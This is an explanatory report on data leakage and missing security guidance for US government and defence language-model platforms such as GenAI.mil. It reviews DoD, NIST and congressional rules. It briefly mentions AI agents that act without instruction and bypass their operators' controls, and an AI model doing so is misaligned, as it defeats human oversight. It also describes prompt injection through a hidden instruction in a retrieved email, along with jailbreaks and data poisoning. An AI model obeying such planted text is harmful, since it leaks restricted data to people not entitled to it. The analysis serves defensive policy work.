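# Cybersecurity of government and defence language models: weaknesses and missing guidelines

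## Government language-model systems and how they are approved

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Governments and armed forces now offer these programs to their staff for drafting, summarising and searching internal documents, and some let the programs act through other software. The best-documented case is the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War. It opened a platform called GenAI.mil to almost its entire workforce in December 2025.

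Two security problems recur in government language-model systems. The first is data leakage, in which information reaches a person or system not entitled to it, through a typed question, a stored record, an answer or the model itself. The second is missing guidance, meaning that the rules an agency must follow contain little or nothing specific to language models. Each problem may be tolerable alone, but together they could allow attacks that neither would allow by itself. For example, an outsider who learns how an agency's assistant works gains little if a rule already keeps the assistant from acting on incoming mail, and the absence of that rule does little harm while no outsider knows what the assistant can access.

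Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, point out that nearly every civilian use of these models has a counterpart in national security, but the setting changes which faults matter most. An invented detail in a summary can be catastrophic if a commander relies on it during a war, and privacy failures and manipulated prompts become far more serious once a model has access to classified information. Caballero and Jenkins think the models are better suited to supporting roles than to leading strategic decisions.

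### How a question becomes a prompt

The model only computes which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a sequence of text. The surrounding software adds that word or fragment to the sequence and keeps running the model in this way until the answer is complete.

A prompt is all the text a language model processes to produce an answer, and the user's question is only part of it. Suppose a logistics officer asks which vehicles in a brigade are overdue for maintenance. The software starts the prompt with standing instructions, which the system's operator wrote to set the assistant's role and limits. It searches a document store and adds the passages that match the question, perhaps two pages of a schedule and part of an email. It then adds earlier turns of the conversation, any file the officer attached, and the question itself.

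The search step, called retrieval, often matches text by meaning rather than by exact words. Software cuts each document into passages in advance and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. The model does not track which users may see which passages, and anything in the prompt can appear in the answer, so the search software has to leave out passages the officer is not allowed to see.

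Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as military doctrine with its acronyms. Unlike retrieval, it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An administrator can delete a document from a retrieval store or hide it from one user, but text used in fine-tuning is much harder to remove, and all users of the model share the same weights.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or databases, through which it can act. The model produces a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. An error in an agent's output may therefore trigger an action, such as sending an email, rather than just misinform a reader as a chatbot's error would.

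A language model receives its standing instructions, retrieved passages, tool results and the user's question as one stream of text. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the operator's instructions precedence, but the markers are in the same stream, and models don't always follow the training. A well-built database program passes the command and the user's input separately, so the input never runs as a command. Language models in general use lack this separation, so a sentence in a retrieved email can work as an instruction. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in this way is called prompt injection.

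### Where sensitive information rests and moves

Designs differ, but most government systems have the parts below.

| Part | What it does | Sensitive information there |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Sends questions and files, displays answers | Pasted text, attachments, saved answers |
| Gateway | Checks the user's identity, filters requests, passes them to a model | Every question and answer in transit |
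| Model | Computes the answer | The whole prompt during processing; traces of training text in the weights |
| Document store | Holds files and the search index | The largest standing collection |
| Tools | Carry out an agent's requests in other systems | Data moving both ways |
| Logs | Record questions, answers and actions for auditors and investigators | Copies of material from all the other parts |

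When an officer asks a question, a passage that only that officer may see can end up in an easily overlooked log that a technician with narrower access can open. Newer products also store information in more places. When the Department of War announced ChatGPT Mil, its military version of ChatGPT, it listed files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users configure themselves) alongside ordinary chat. Grok for Government offers persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" that store institutional knowledge, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

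The document store may also hold documents from outside the agency. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (December 2025) cites an unnamed defence official who said that Google's product on the platform drew by default on cached web pages. Earlier military tools had relied on collections chosen by users or their units. The official said users could switch the web content off, but nobody had trained them to look for the setting. Google confirmed that the platform uses retrieval and pointed to a document on how it curates its index, but did not answer detailed questions. If the official is right, text by outside authors was entering prompts on a government system from the first day.

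### From the information to the authorisation

An official approving a system first considers what information it will hold. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that law or policy requires agencies to protect. Classified information is information that could damage national security if disclosed. Its grade (confidential, secret or top secret) depends on how severe the damage would be. A spill occurs when information enters a system not approved for its sensitivity, for example when someone pastes a secret paragraph into an unclassified chatbot.

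Language models complicate even this first step. Under a principle called classification by combination, certain unclassified facts become classified when someone puts them together, and Caballero and Jenkins report that the department's early task force on generative AI was studying how language models affect this. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of vulnerabilities that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security products, so Lee has an interest in raising the concern, but his example requires only ordinary retrieval. The labels on documents are not fully reliable either. ExecutiveGov's *Steve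 Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an Air Force notice of August 2026 linked outdated programs to high error rates and frequent overclassification. A search tool that filters by label will repeat those errors.

Next, the official rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Confidentiality is lost when an answer includes a passage the user is not allowed to see. Integrity is lost when someone tampers with a stored document, which changes the answers that depend on it. Availability is lost when the system is down during an operation that relies on it.

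Large models usually run in cloud data centres, which the department grades using the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) impact levels, based on how sensitive the data are. Level 2 is for public or low-risk information, and levels 4 and 5 are for CUI. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes level 5 as the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 covers data up to secret, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, and Breaking Defense (2026) calls level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Impact levels grade the hosting environment and do not measure how well a model resists manipulation.

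The ratings determine which controls apply. A control is a numbered security requirement from a government catalogue. For example, AC-6 (least privilege) limits each user and program to the access its task requires. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. In July 2025 the department published an AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide to help fit the process to AI. Assessors then check the controls, and a named official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This formal acceptance is called an authorisation to operate (ATO), and a system needs one before use.

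Preparing a commercial model takes months. A former defence official called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff must find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026. An OpenAI official expected deployment in early July, but it launched on 31 August. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department is piloting AI agents to automate parts of the ATO process. Stanley, the department's AI chief, wants them to take over compliance paperwork.

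### The first systems, in the United States and elsewhere

The Defense Department set up Task Force Lima in August 2023, within its Chief Digital and AI Office, to find low-risk uses for generative AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said most commercial systems were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles. The task force issued early guidance and worked on a sandbox for experiments. In late 2024, the office announced plans to close it.

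Meanwhile, the services took different approaches. According to the survey by Caballero and Jenkins, Air Mobility Command generates campaign simulations from written narratives, a Pacific Air Forces team summarised incoming mission reports at a hackathon, and the Marine Corps is building a planning model called Hermes with the company Scale AI. The Navy advised against using commercial models for operational purposes until it had investigated the security requirements, and the Space Force temporarily banned generative AI for official work in October 2023. But thousands of intelligence analysts were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises open-source material.

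NIPRGPT was the first of these tools to be widely used. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it, and the Air Force deployed it in 2024 on designated unclassified systems. About 700,000 people across the Pentagon used it, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, a May 2026 article from SOAA, an association for special operations personnel. The Army blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025 over "cybersecurity and data governance", which shows that one part of the department may judge a tool's risk differently from the part that approved it. The tool shut down on 31 December 2025.

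As of January 2026, the Army planned to keep its CamoGPT tool, which has no web access but can process classified information on SIPRNet, the US defence department's secret-level network. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* also reported in February that Army staff would keep at least some access to their older models.

Many of the examples from other countries come from civil administration. Albania launched a virtual assistant for public services in December 2023 and a second version in 2024 that handles some steps of an application, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025). Dutch developers were building Codi, which gathers material from existing documents and earlier answers to help officials with more than 3,000 parliamentary questions a year. Because Codi retrieves passages from government papers, its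 operators also have to decide which ones a given official may see. Among military examples, Caballero and Jenkins mention a British contract for a language model in the Army's virtual training and a NATO agency's plan for an agent to do routine IT support.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, from Starshield AI, joined it on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude did not, although officials had announced it, because the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for any lawful purpose. By February 2026 every military branch except the Coast Guard had adopted the platform. The Navy required its commands to move to it by 30 April, as Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*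 (2026) reports.

The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports more than one million unique users after two months. The department counted 1.3 million after five months and 1.7 million by July. The figure released in September was weekly instead, with more than two million users in one week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so either many people joined within weeks or the department changed how it counts. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* that "maybe 80,000" people had used AI across the department before the launch. That is hard to reconcile with NIPRGPT's 700,000 users, though he may have meant regular users. The platform is certainly used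 at large scale, but the exact totals are best read as the department's announcements.

Staff can also build agents on the platform, and had made about 100,000 by late April 2026. That total doesn't show how many can reach other systems and how many are little more than saved instructions. One of these agents, built by a Pentagon task force with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the task force's leader. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command is developing agents to secure, defend and attack networks, though its commander said in October that a human still checks all their work.

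A separate programme covers classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from May 2026, announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their models at levels 6 and 7. Edwards, citing Defense One, says such models are on GenAI.mil itself. However, the same article quotes Stanley as only "looking at" higher classification levels for the platform, and Military Times still described it at the end of August as a level 5 platform for unclassified work. The article most likely treated the two programmes as one.

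A week after the launch, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had still issued no comprehensive guide or formal training beyond a ban on uploading personal data. Service members asked where their questions went, who could read them and whether they would be used to train the commercial models. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company builds AI for the military, warned that people paste in planning details and internal emails to get a better answer. Harper (2026) noted in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* that the department's February press release on the planned addition of ChatGPT did not address data leakage.

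OpenAI has since said that data on GenAI.mil stay inside the government environment and do not train its public models. That answers one of the staff's questions, but not the question of who inside the government can read the logs. Under Navy guidance, staff may enter CUI but not personal or health information. Such rules govern what users type but do not settle what a model may retrieve or which tools an agent may use, and the department's leaders want to make more data accessible. "You are going to share your data, you're going to expose your data," Andrew Mapes, Stanley's principal deputy, said in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). His office's data work already spans 800 sources.

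## Which security rules apply and what they leave out

Apart from rules on what staff may type into language models, the Defense Department (DoD) relies on its general computer security rules and one guide on AI. Some researchers want protections designed specifically for defence language models. Whether such guidance is missing depends on what the existing documents contain.

In *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* (2025), Yorkman and Reith of the Air Force Institute of Technology argue for tailored protections. The paper surveys the literature and reports no experiments. It sorts the risks into two classes. Vulnerability-centric risks arise from weaknesses in the model, such as data leakage, bias and misinformation, and can do harm without an attacker. Threat-centric risks come from an adversary who manipulates prompts or poisons the training data, which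 means planting material in it to change how the trained model behaves. Yorkman and Reith discuss the two classes separately and do not describe an attack that needs both, such as one in which leaked details of a system help an outsider manipulate it.

Yorkman and Reith report four gaps in existing defences, all mainly shortcomings of the technology. Current models adapt poorly to the department's strict rules for handling classified information. Software that watches a model's answers for signs of an attack is often too slow or too inaccurate for use during a mission. Balancing the training data to reduce bias can make answers less accurate. The most demanding defences need more computing power than a remote unit may have. Yorkman and Reith recommend security frameworks tailored to defence and automated checks that a model's answers comply with policy, but they never say that tailored guidance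 is missing.

Yorkman and Reith's survey would be weak evidence for that claim anyway, because its reference list omits the Tailoring Guide. The department published the first version of the guide on 2 July 2024, and Yorkman and Reith were still consulting web sources in February 2025. They cite other publications, including the department's zero-trust strategy, its data and AI strategy and the memo that created Task Force Lima, so they either overlooked the guide or left it out.

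The survey also covers less of a working system than its title suggests. Yorkman and Reith define data leakage as a model retaining and disclosing sensitive text from its training, which excludes leaks through retrieval and logs. They mention retrieval only as a way to reduce misinformation by drawing answers from verified documents. They define prompt manipulation as an adversary writing a malicious prompt, and do not discuss instructions hidden in a document that the model reads. The department's own guide has similar gaps.

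### What the Tailoring Guide contains

The current version of the Guide, DoD (2025), applies to any AI system that the department operates or that a contractor operates for it. Department policy requires every organisation to take its controls from CNSSI 1253, an instruction of the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. Organisations must also follow the Risk Management Framework, the department's process for approving systems. The Guide supplements these mandatory rules with advice on which controls matter most for AI.

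The Guide's advice covers a system from design and purchase to disposal. For each of four phases, it pairs a set of threats with a general mitigation and lists relevant controls.

| Phase | Threats | General mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | Compromised hardware, data, software or models from a supplier | Set standards for suppliers and find trustworthy ones |
| Development | Poisoned data, unauthorised access, wrong settings, use of stolen training data to build a substitute model | Secure the training environment and monitor the training |
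| Deployment and use | 23 entries, from denial of service to theft of the model | Secure the operating environment |
| Monitoring | Evasion of the model, floods of junk data, inputs that run up costs | Build strong monitoring and protect it from misdirection |

Most of the threats are taken from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, compiles it from real incidents and the work of red teams, who attack systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses.

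Each control is marked for the infrastructure layer, the AI model or both. The infrastructure layer is the hosting environment, including its computing power, storage and networks. For a deployed system, AC-6 (least privilege) is marked for both, while physical access authorisation is marked only for infrastructure. The marks help a team work out which protections a model inherits from its host and which it needs for itself. DoD describes the controls for models as the most significant change in version 2, and most of the other changes as minor administrative edits.

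Parts of the Guide suit language models well, although DoD wrote them for AI in general. It says data security plans should consider the risk of aggregating information. It also says teams should examine a system's outputs, at least at every reauthorisation, to decide whether the system belongs at a different impact level. Both recommendations are relevant to Garrett Lee's example, in which separate records combined to form an assessment of vulnerabilities. An AI system that interacts with systems outside its boundary needs an agreement that describes the connection and the authority for it, which would cover many agents. When an organisation retires a system, it has to dispose of the model's weights and test results as carefully as the data.

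### How much the Guide leaves to its readers

System owners and their teams decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible, and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. Nobody may skip the authorisation process, and owners must document any departure from the normal controls so that the authorising official can judge the risk. But two offices could both follow the Guide and still protect the same assistant differently, much as the Army and the Air Force disagreed over NIPRGPT.

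The Guide does not apply retroactively, but organisations should use it when they update an older system, where feasible, and in their annual review of controls. The Air Force announced NIPRGPT on 10 June 2024, three weeks before the first version of the Guide, so the tool counted as an existing system. GenAI.mil opened five months after version 2, so it has no such exemption.

DoD also leaves zero trust out of the Guide. Under zero trust, a system checks each request for access, even from inside the network, instead of trusting everyone who has logged in. For a language model, one of the main questions is whether the search software fetches documents using the officer's permissions or its own. Yorkman and Reith recommend access controls in line with zero trust to manage how a model interacts with sensitive data. The department does adapt zero trust to particular kinds of system. In July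 2026, the public library of the Department of War's Chief Information Officer included a zero-trust document for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, but listed no equivalent for AI.

The Guide's only sentence on classification requires AI systems for sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material under special access restrictions, to follow existing defence and intelligence policies. The Guide does not otherwise distinguish a chatbot for unclassified work from one on a secret network. This omission matters more since May 2026, when the department announced its agreements to deploy commercial models at levels 6 and 7.

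### One mitigation for 23 threats

DoD gives the same mitigation for all 23 threats to deployed systems. Organisations must secure the operating environment with suitable configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring, in line with five department instructions. DoD then lists about 120 controls and sub-controls without matching them to individual threats, so a team worried about one threat has to work out which controls would help. The listed threats also differ in kind. "Denial of Service" is an attack, "Misconfiguration" is the owner's mistake, and "ML-Enabled Product or Service" is hard to understand as a threat without the ATLAS catalogue.

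Seven of the entries concern ways to identify, copy or steal a model. None mentions the documents that a system fetches to answer a question. The models on GenAI.mil are commercial products, so the department's own documents probably need the most protection there.

One entry is "Injection Attacks", which the Guide never defines. It could mean "data injection", which DoD uses elsewhere for adding material to a training set, or the older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The Guide's text and tables do not contain the words "prompt", "retrieval" or "agent", so they never name prompt injection. They mention large language models only in the full name of Task Force Lima.

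The missing terms make the controls harder to apply. Suppose an assistant for maintenance records retrieves an email containing a hidden instruction to include other units' readiness figures in its answer. Three of the listed controls seem relevant:

- SI-10 (information input validation) requires checks on what enters a system. Software can check that a date field contains a date, but an email may contain any text. The Guide does not specify whether a retrieved email counts as input.
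- SI-15 (information output filtering) could catch the figures before they reach the officer, provided the filter has access to a record of what that officer may see.
- AC-6 (least privilege) could keep the figures out of the prompt altogether if the team applies it to the account that the search software uses. DoD does advise limiting what such service accounts may do, but the advice is in the section on infrastructure for developing models.

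A skilled team could build a good defence from these controls, but it would have to make all of these interpretations itself.

The Guide also lists 21 auditing controls for development, including the protection of audit records and monitoring for disclosed information, but none for deployed systems. Deployed systems still keep logs because the department's general rules require audit controls, but the Guide contains no warning to their owners about the sensitive material in those logs.

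IR-9, the control for responding to spills, is on the list for deployed systems but is marked only for infrastructure. That marking makes sense when a secret paragraph has entered a log or document store, but cleaning the infrastructure would not be enough if someone had used the paragraph to fine-tune a model.

Much of the Guide seems to assume that the department trains its own models. It describes data scientists who gather and prepare data, algorithms that become models through training, and conditions for retraining. But the models on GenAI.mil come already trained from suppliers. DoD requires suppliers to meet the same security standards as the organisation using the system, but many of the development controls apply to a training environment that the department does not run. Other controls are so general that it is unclear what they mean for a model. For example, the Guide marks "Partially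 Ordered Dependencies", a software engineering principle, as a priority for AI models without explaining how a file of weights could satisfy it.

DoD calls the tables a reasonable starting point and directs readers to the ATLAS website, which MITRE keeps updating, for more detail. It also tells readers to use the Guide alongside two department memoranda on generative AI, from October 2023 and July 2024. These may fill some of the gaps, but DoD says they also mention the need to follow cybersecurity policy, so a team looking there for security requirements may be referred back to the general rules.

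The department has had tailored guidance since 2024 in the form of a guide for AI. However, the Guide does not address the features that set language-model systems apart from other AI, especially that they read untrusted text and use tools.

### Newer defence rules

On 24 September 2025, ten weeks after version 2 of the Guide, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework, which it criticised for relying too heavily on static checklists and manual work. The Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of assessments across systems.

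The announcement does not mention AI. Continuous monitoring could suit AI systems, which may change while in use, but the department did not specify what to monitor in a language model. The Guide still uses the steps of the old framework. In July 2026 the Chief Information Officer's library listed both the Guide and the instruction behind the old framework, but no other security guidance specific to AI. Teams may therefore have to fit the Guide's advice into the new phases themselves. The library also has a section of memos that require a department access card, so there may be rules the public cannot see.

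Congress has ordered a broader policy in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all of the department's AI and machine-learning systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The policy must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The department is to add the policy to its existing cybersecurity frameworks. Because it mentions jailbreaks, the law addresses language models more directly than the Guide does, but a user who prompts a model to break its rules poses a different problem from an email that does so without the user's knowledge.

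GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* puts the policy's deadline at 180 days, which would be 16 June 2026. Congress also asked for a report on threats and security measures. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, an entry in a database of AI laws, says the report is due on 31 August 2026, but that date comes from a machine-generated summary that no editor had reviewed.

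It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. The Chief Information Officer's library did not list the policy on 19 July, a month after the first deadline, but the department may have issued it elsewhere or restricted access to it.

Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI and machine-learning technology the department buys. The department must weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the resulting standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Suppliers could then have to meet them even if a system's owner would not have chosen to apply them.

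Another provision, section 6601, directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Like much of the Tailoring Guide's threat list, it concerns protecting the model itself.

In June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that it requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability. The memorandum also directs the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget to issue policies on governing AI. The committee is well placed to fill the gap on classified systems because it publishes the instruction from which the department takes its controls.

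The department has issued mandatory contract guidance for large language models, but it covers the truthfulness and political neutrality of their answers. From October 2026, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a potentially noncompliant answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The department can treat a supplier's failure to correct a violation as a breach of a material contract term. Officials may also ask suppliers about training, evaluations and safeguards, which could produce information useful for security.

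### Civilian guidance still in draft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is developing the most closely tailored security guidance. It has renamed some of its projects because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Older documents keep their original titles.

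NIST is planning control overlays for five uses of AI, based on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays will cover language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents working together, predictive AI (such as systems that classify or forecast), and developers. The overlay for assistants could specify how input validation applies to a retrieved email, or whose permissions the search software should use.

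However, NIST began with predictive AI. It had aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which started in October 2025. By early December 2026 the project page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, which NIST (2026) released for discussion in January. The overlays for assistants and agents therefore exist only as proposals. NIST intends organisations to use as many or as few of the finished overlays' suggestions as they find useful, so an overlay would become compulsory only if the Defense Department or another authority adopted it.

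The Cyber AI Profile is more general. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a set of security goals for whole organisations, to AI. Its three areas are the security of AI systems, the use of AI to defend networks, and attacks that use AI. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites examples from power grids and customer service, which suggests a broad audience. According to the Tailoring Guide, such profiles address the organisation as a whole, whereas the guide provides controls for a particular system. An official could use the Profile to set priorities for an agency but would still need controls to secure its chatbot.

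NIST published a preliminary draft of the Profile in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). It had planned to release a fuller draft in 2026. Three working sessions took place in April and May, but in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The Profile is also nonbinding, as Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes.

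Work on agents has moved faster in NIST's catalogue of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), published as a draft on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, provides a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and describes ways to reduce the harm. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. A security team could use this vocabulary to describe a threat that is missing from the Tailoring Guide. But the draft is a foundation for later standards and practice guides, and it does not specify which protections an authorising official should require.

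NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have also jointly issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary guidance for developers of frontier AI, covering training and evaluation. They are not intended for an agency whose deployed assistant misuses its email access, but such an agency could use some of the steps, such as confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work.

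The table compares these US documents, with their status as of late 2026.

| Document | Date and status | Binding? | Specific to government? | Prompts, retrieval, injection, agents and classified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring Guide, version 2 | July 2025; in the department's library in July 2026 | No, but the underlying policies are | Yes, defence | Lists undefined "Injection Attacks"; does not name prompts, retrieval or agents; refers to existing policy for the most sensitive intelligence |
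| Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct | Announced September 2025 | Department-wide process | Yes, defence | Announcement does not mention AI |
| Defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Law since December 2025; completion of the policy unclear | Yes | Yes, defence | Section 1512 names jailbreaks and data poisoning; covers all the department's AI systems |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Directs agencies | Yes, national security | Orders security testing and further policy on AI |
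| Defence contract guidance for language models | October 2026 | Yes | Yes, defence | Covers the truthfulness and neutrality of answers |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper August 2025; predictive AI outline January 2026 | No | No, though based on a government catalogue | Proposes overlays for language-model assistants and agents |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft December 2025; comments under review | No | No | Sets organisation-wide goals, including for the security of AI systems |
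| NIST attack taxonomy | Draft November 2026 | No | No | Focuses on attacks on agents and ways to limit them |
| NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices | October 2026 | No | No, for frontier developers | Cover agents that bypass controls during training or evaluation |

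## Deciding what staff may enter

The Tailoring Guide and the NIST drafts are for people who build or approve systems. Staff who only use a chatbot need to know which texts they may enter. They can leak information in three ways. A person might type sensitive text into a public service, or classified text into a government service approved only for unclassified work. Several people might also enter texts that are each allowed but together reveal something sensitive.

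The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the US National Archives oversees how agencies protect classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI). In a notice of 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibits staff from entering either into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise connected" to environments without the required protection. The rule covers public chatbots and secret text entered into an unclassified government system, but not combinations of texts that are each permitted.

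Taken literally, ISOO's notice bars CUI from any "Internet-enabled" system, which could cover GenAI.mil. In its launch statement, the War Department (2025) described the platform's tools as certified for CUI, but also said that Gemini draws on Google Search to make its answers more reliable. ISOO more likely means systems whose connections lack accreditation, because it goes on to describe "one-way" systems that take in public web data but keep users' information inside a set boundary. It does not state whether staff may enter CUI into those systems, and advises agencies to involve their technology, security and classification staff in the decision. These officials would also have to check the search function, since an assistant that turns a user's question into a web search may send part of the question outside the boundary.

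### Sensitive text in a public service

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", according to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked ChatGPT for most staff, but Gottumukkala had obtained special permission. The uploads set off automated alerts, and senior officials reviewed the possible damage in August 2025. DHS has not published the outcome.

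Eastern Eye's *US cyber chief uploaded sensitive government files to ChatGPT despite security warnings* reports several warnings in the first week of August, but CISA said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July. Either the warnings came weeks late or one of the dates is wrong. Either way, the sensors apparently recorded the uploads without stopping them.

Unnamed officials provided the account of the documents. CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception, "with DHS controls in place", but its quoted statement did not address what he uploaded. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked CISA for a list of the documents, the findings of the review and any guidance Gottumukkala had received. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reports that Gottumukkala moved to a post at DHS headquarters later that month. In a June letter to his successor,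 Grassley (2026) still called the matter "allegations".

The uploads certainly gave OpenAI a copy of the documents that the government does not control. Some coverage suggested that they could also have exposed the documents to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. However, other users could see parts of the documents only if OpenAI trained a model on the text and the model later reproduced it.

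In May 2025, DHS's chief information officer, Antoine McCord, withdrew approval for commercial chatbots and directed staff to an internal one called DHSChat, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security cuts off access to ChatGPT and other commercial AI*. DHSChat keeps data inside federal systems, as Lacsina notes in *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. The exception for Gottumukkala bypassed both the ban and the protection of the internal chatbot. An agency that grants such exceptions could at least limit them to public information and have the gateway block uploads of marked files.

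### Classified text in an approved service

GenAI.mil is allowed to hold CUI but not classified information. The military runs its secret networks separately from its unclassified ones, so a user cannot simply paste a paragraph from one to the other. Users are more likely to enter secret text from memory or notes, or in a document with the wrong marking. A user who retypes a paragraph usually leaves out the marking that software could have recognised.

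An uploaded file can also contain more than the user sees. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* that a model processes a file's metadata, tracked changes and hidden text. If an officer deletes a secret sentence while change tracking is on, the sentence is still in the file.

The commercial models planned for classified networks would give staff a proper place to ask classified questions. But people who use similar assistants at several classification levels may more easily forget which one they are using.

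### Guidance and training for GenAI.mil users

On launch day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to start using the platform immediately and make it part of their daily work (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The War Department called the tools "secure for operational use". A hurried reader could take that phrase as permission to enter operational plans, many of which are classified.

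Accounts of the training differ. The department announced free sessions for all employees, and an article from Joint Base San Antonio pointed readers to online training. But a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that the tool had arrived with no training. A reservist said the platform contained policies and terms of use, but users had to find them themselves. These accounts could all be true if the training was optional and many people did not know about it. The department described its sessions as a way to build confidence in using AI, which is a different aim from teaching people what to leave out of a prompt.

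Clearer rules followed within weeks. Like the Navy, the Marine Corps allowed CUI on the platform but not personal or health information, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps Adopts GenAI.mil Platform*. These rules are hard to follow because many kinds of personal information are themselves CUI, so users cannot rely on the CUI marking alone to decide what they may enter. Some of the first uses that DefenseScoop heard about were award packages and performance reviews, which are full of details about named people.

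Later training seems to have focused on getting people to use the tools. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* (July 2026), the Marine Corps' AI lead said training should drive adoption and make staff comfortable with the technology. According to the Defense Logistics Agency, a June course there taught staff to ask four questions before using AI, including where it could increase their capacity. None of the four questions is about whether staff may enter the information into the tool.

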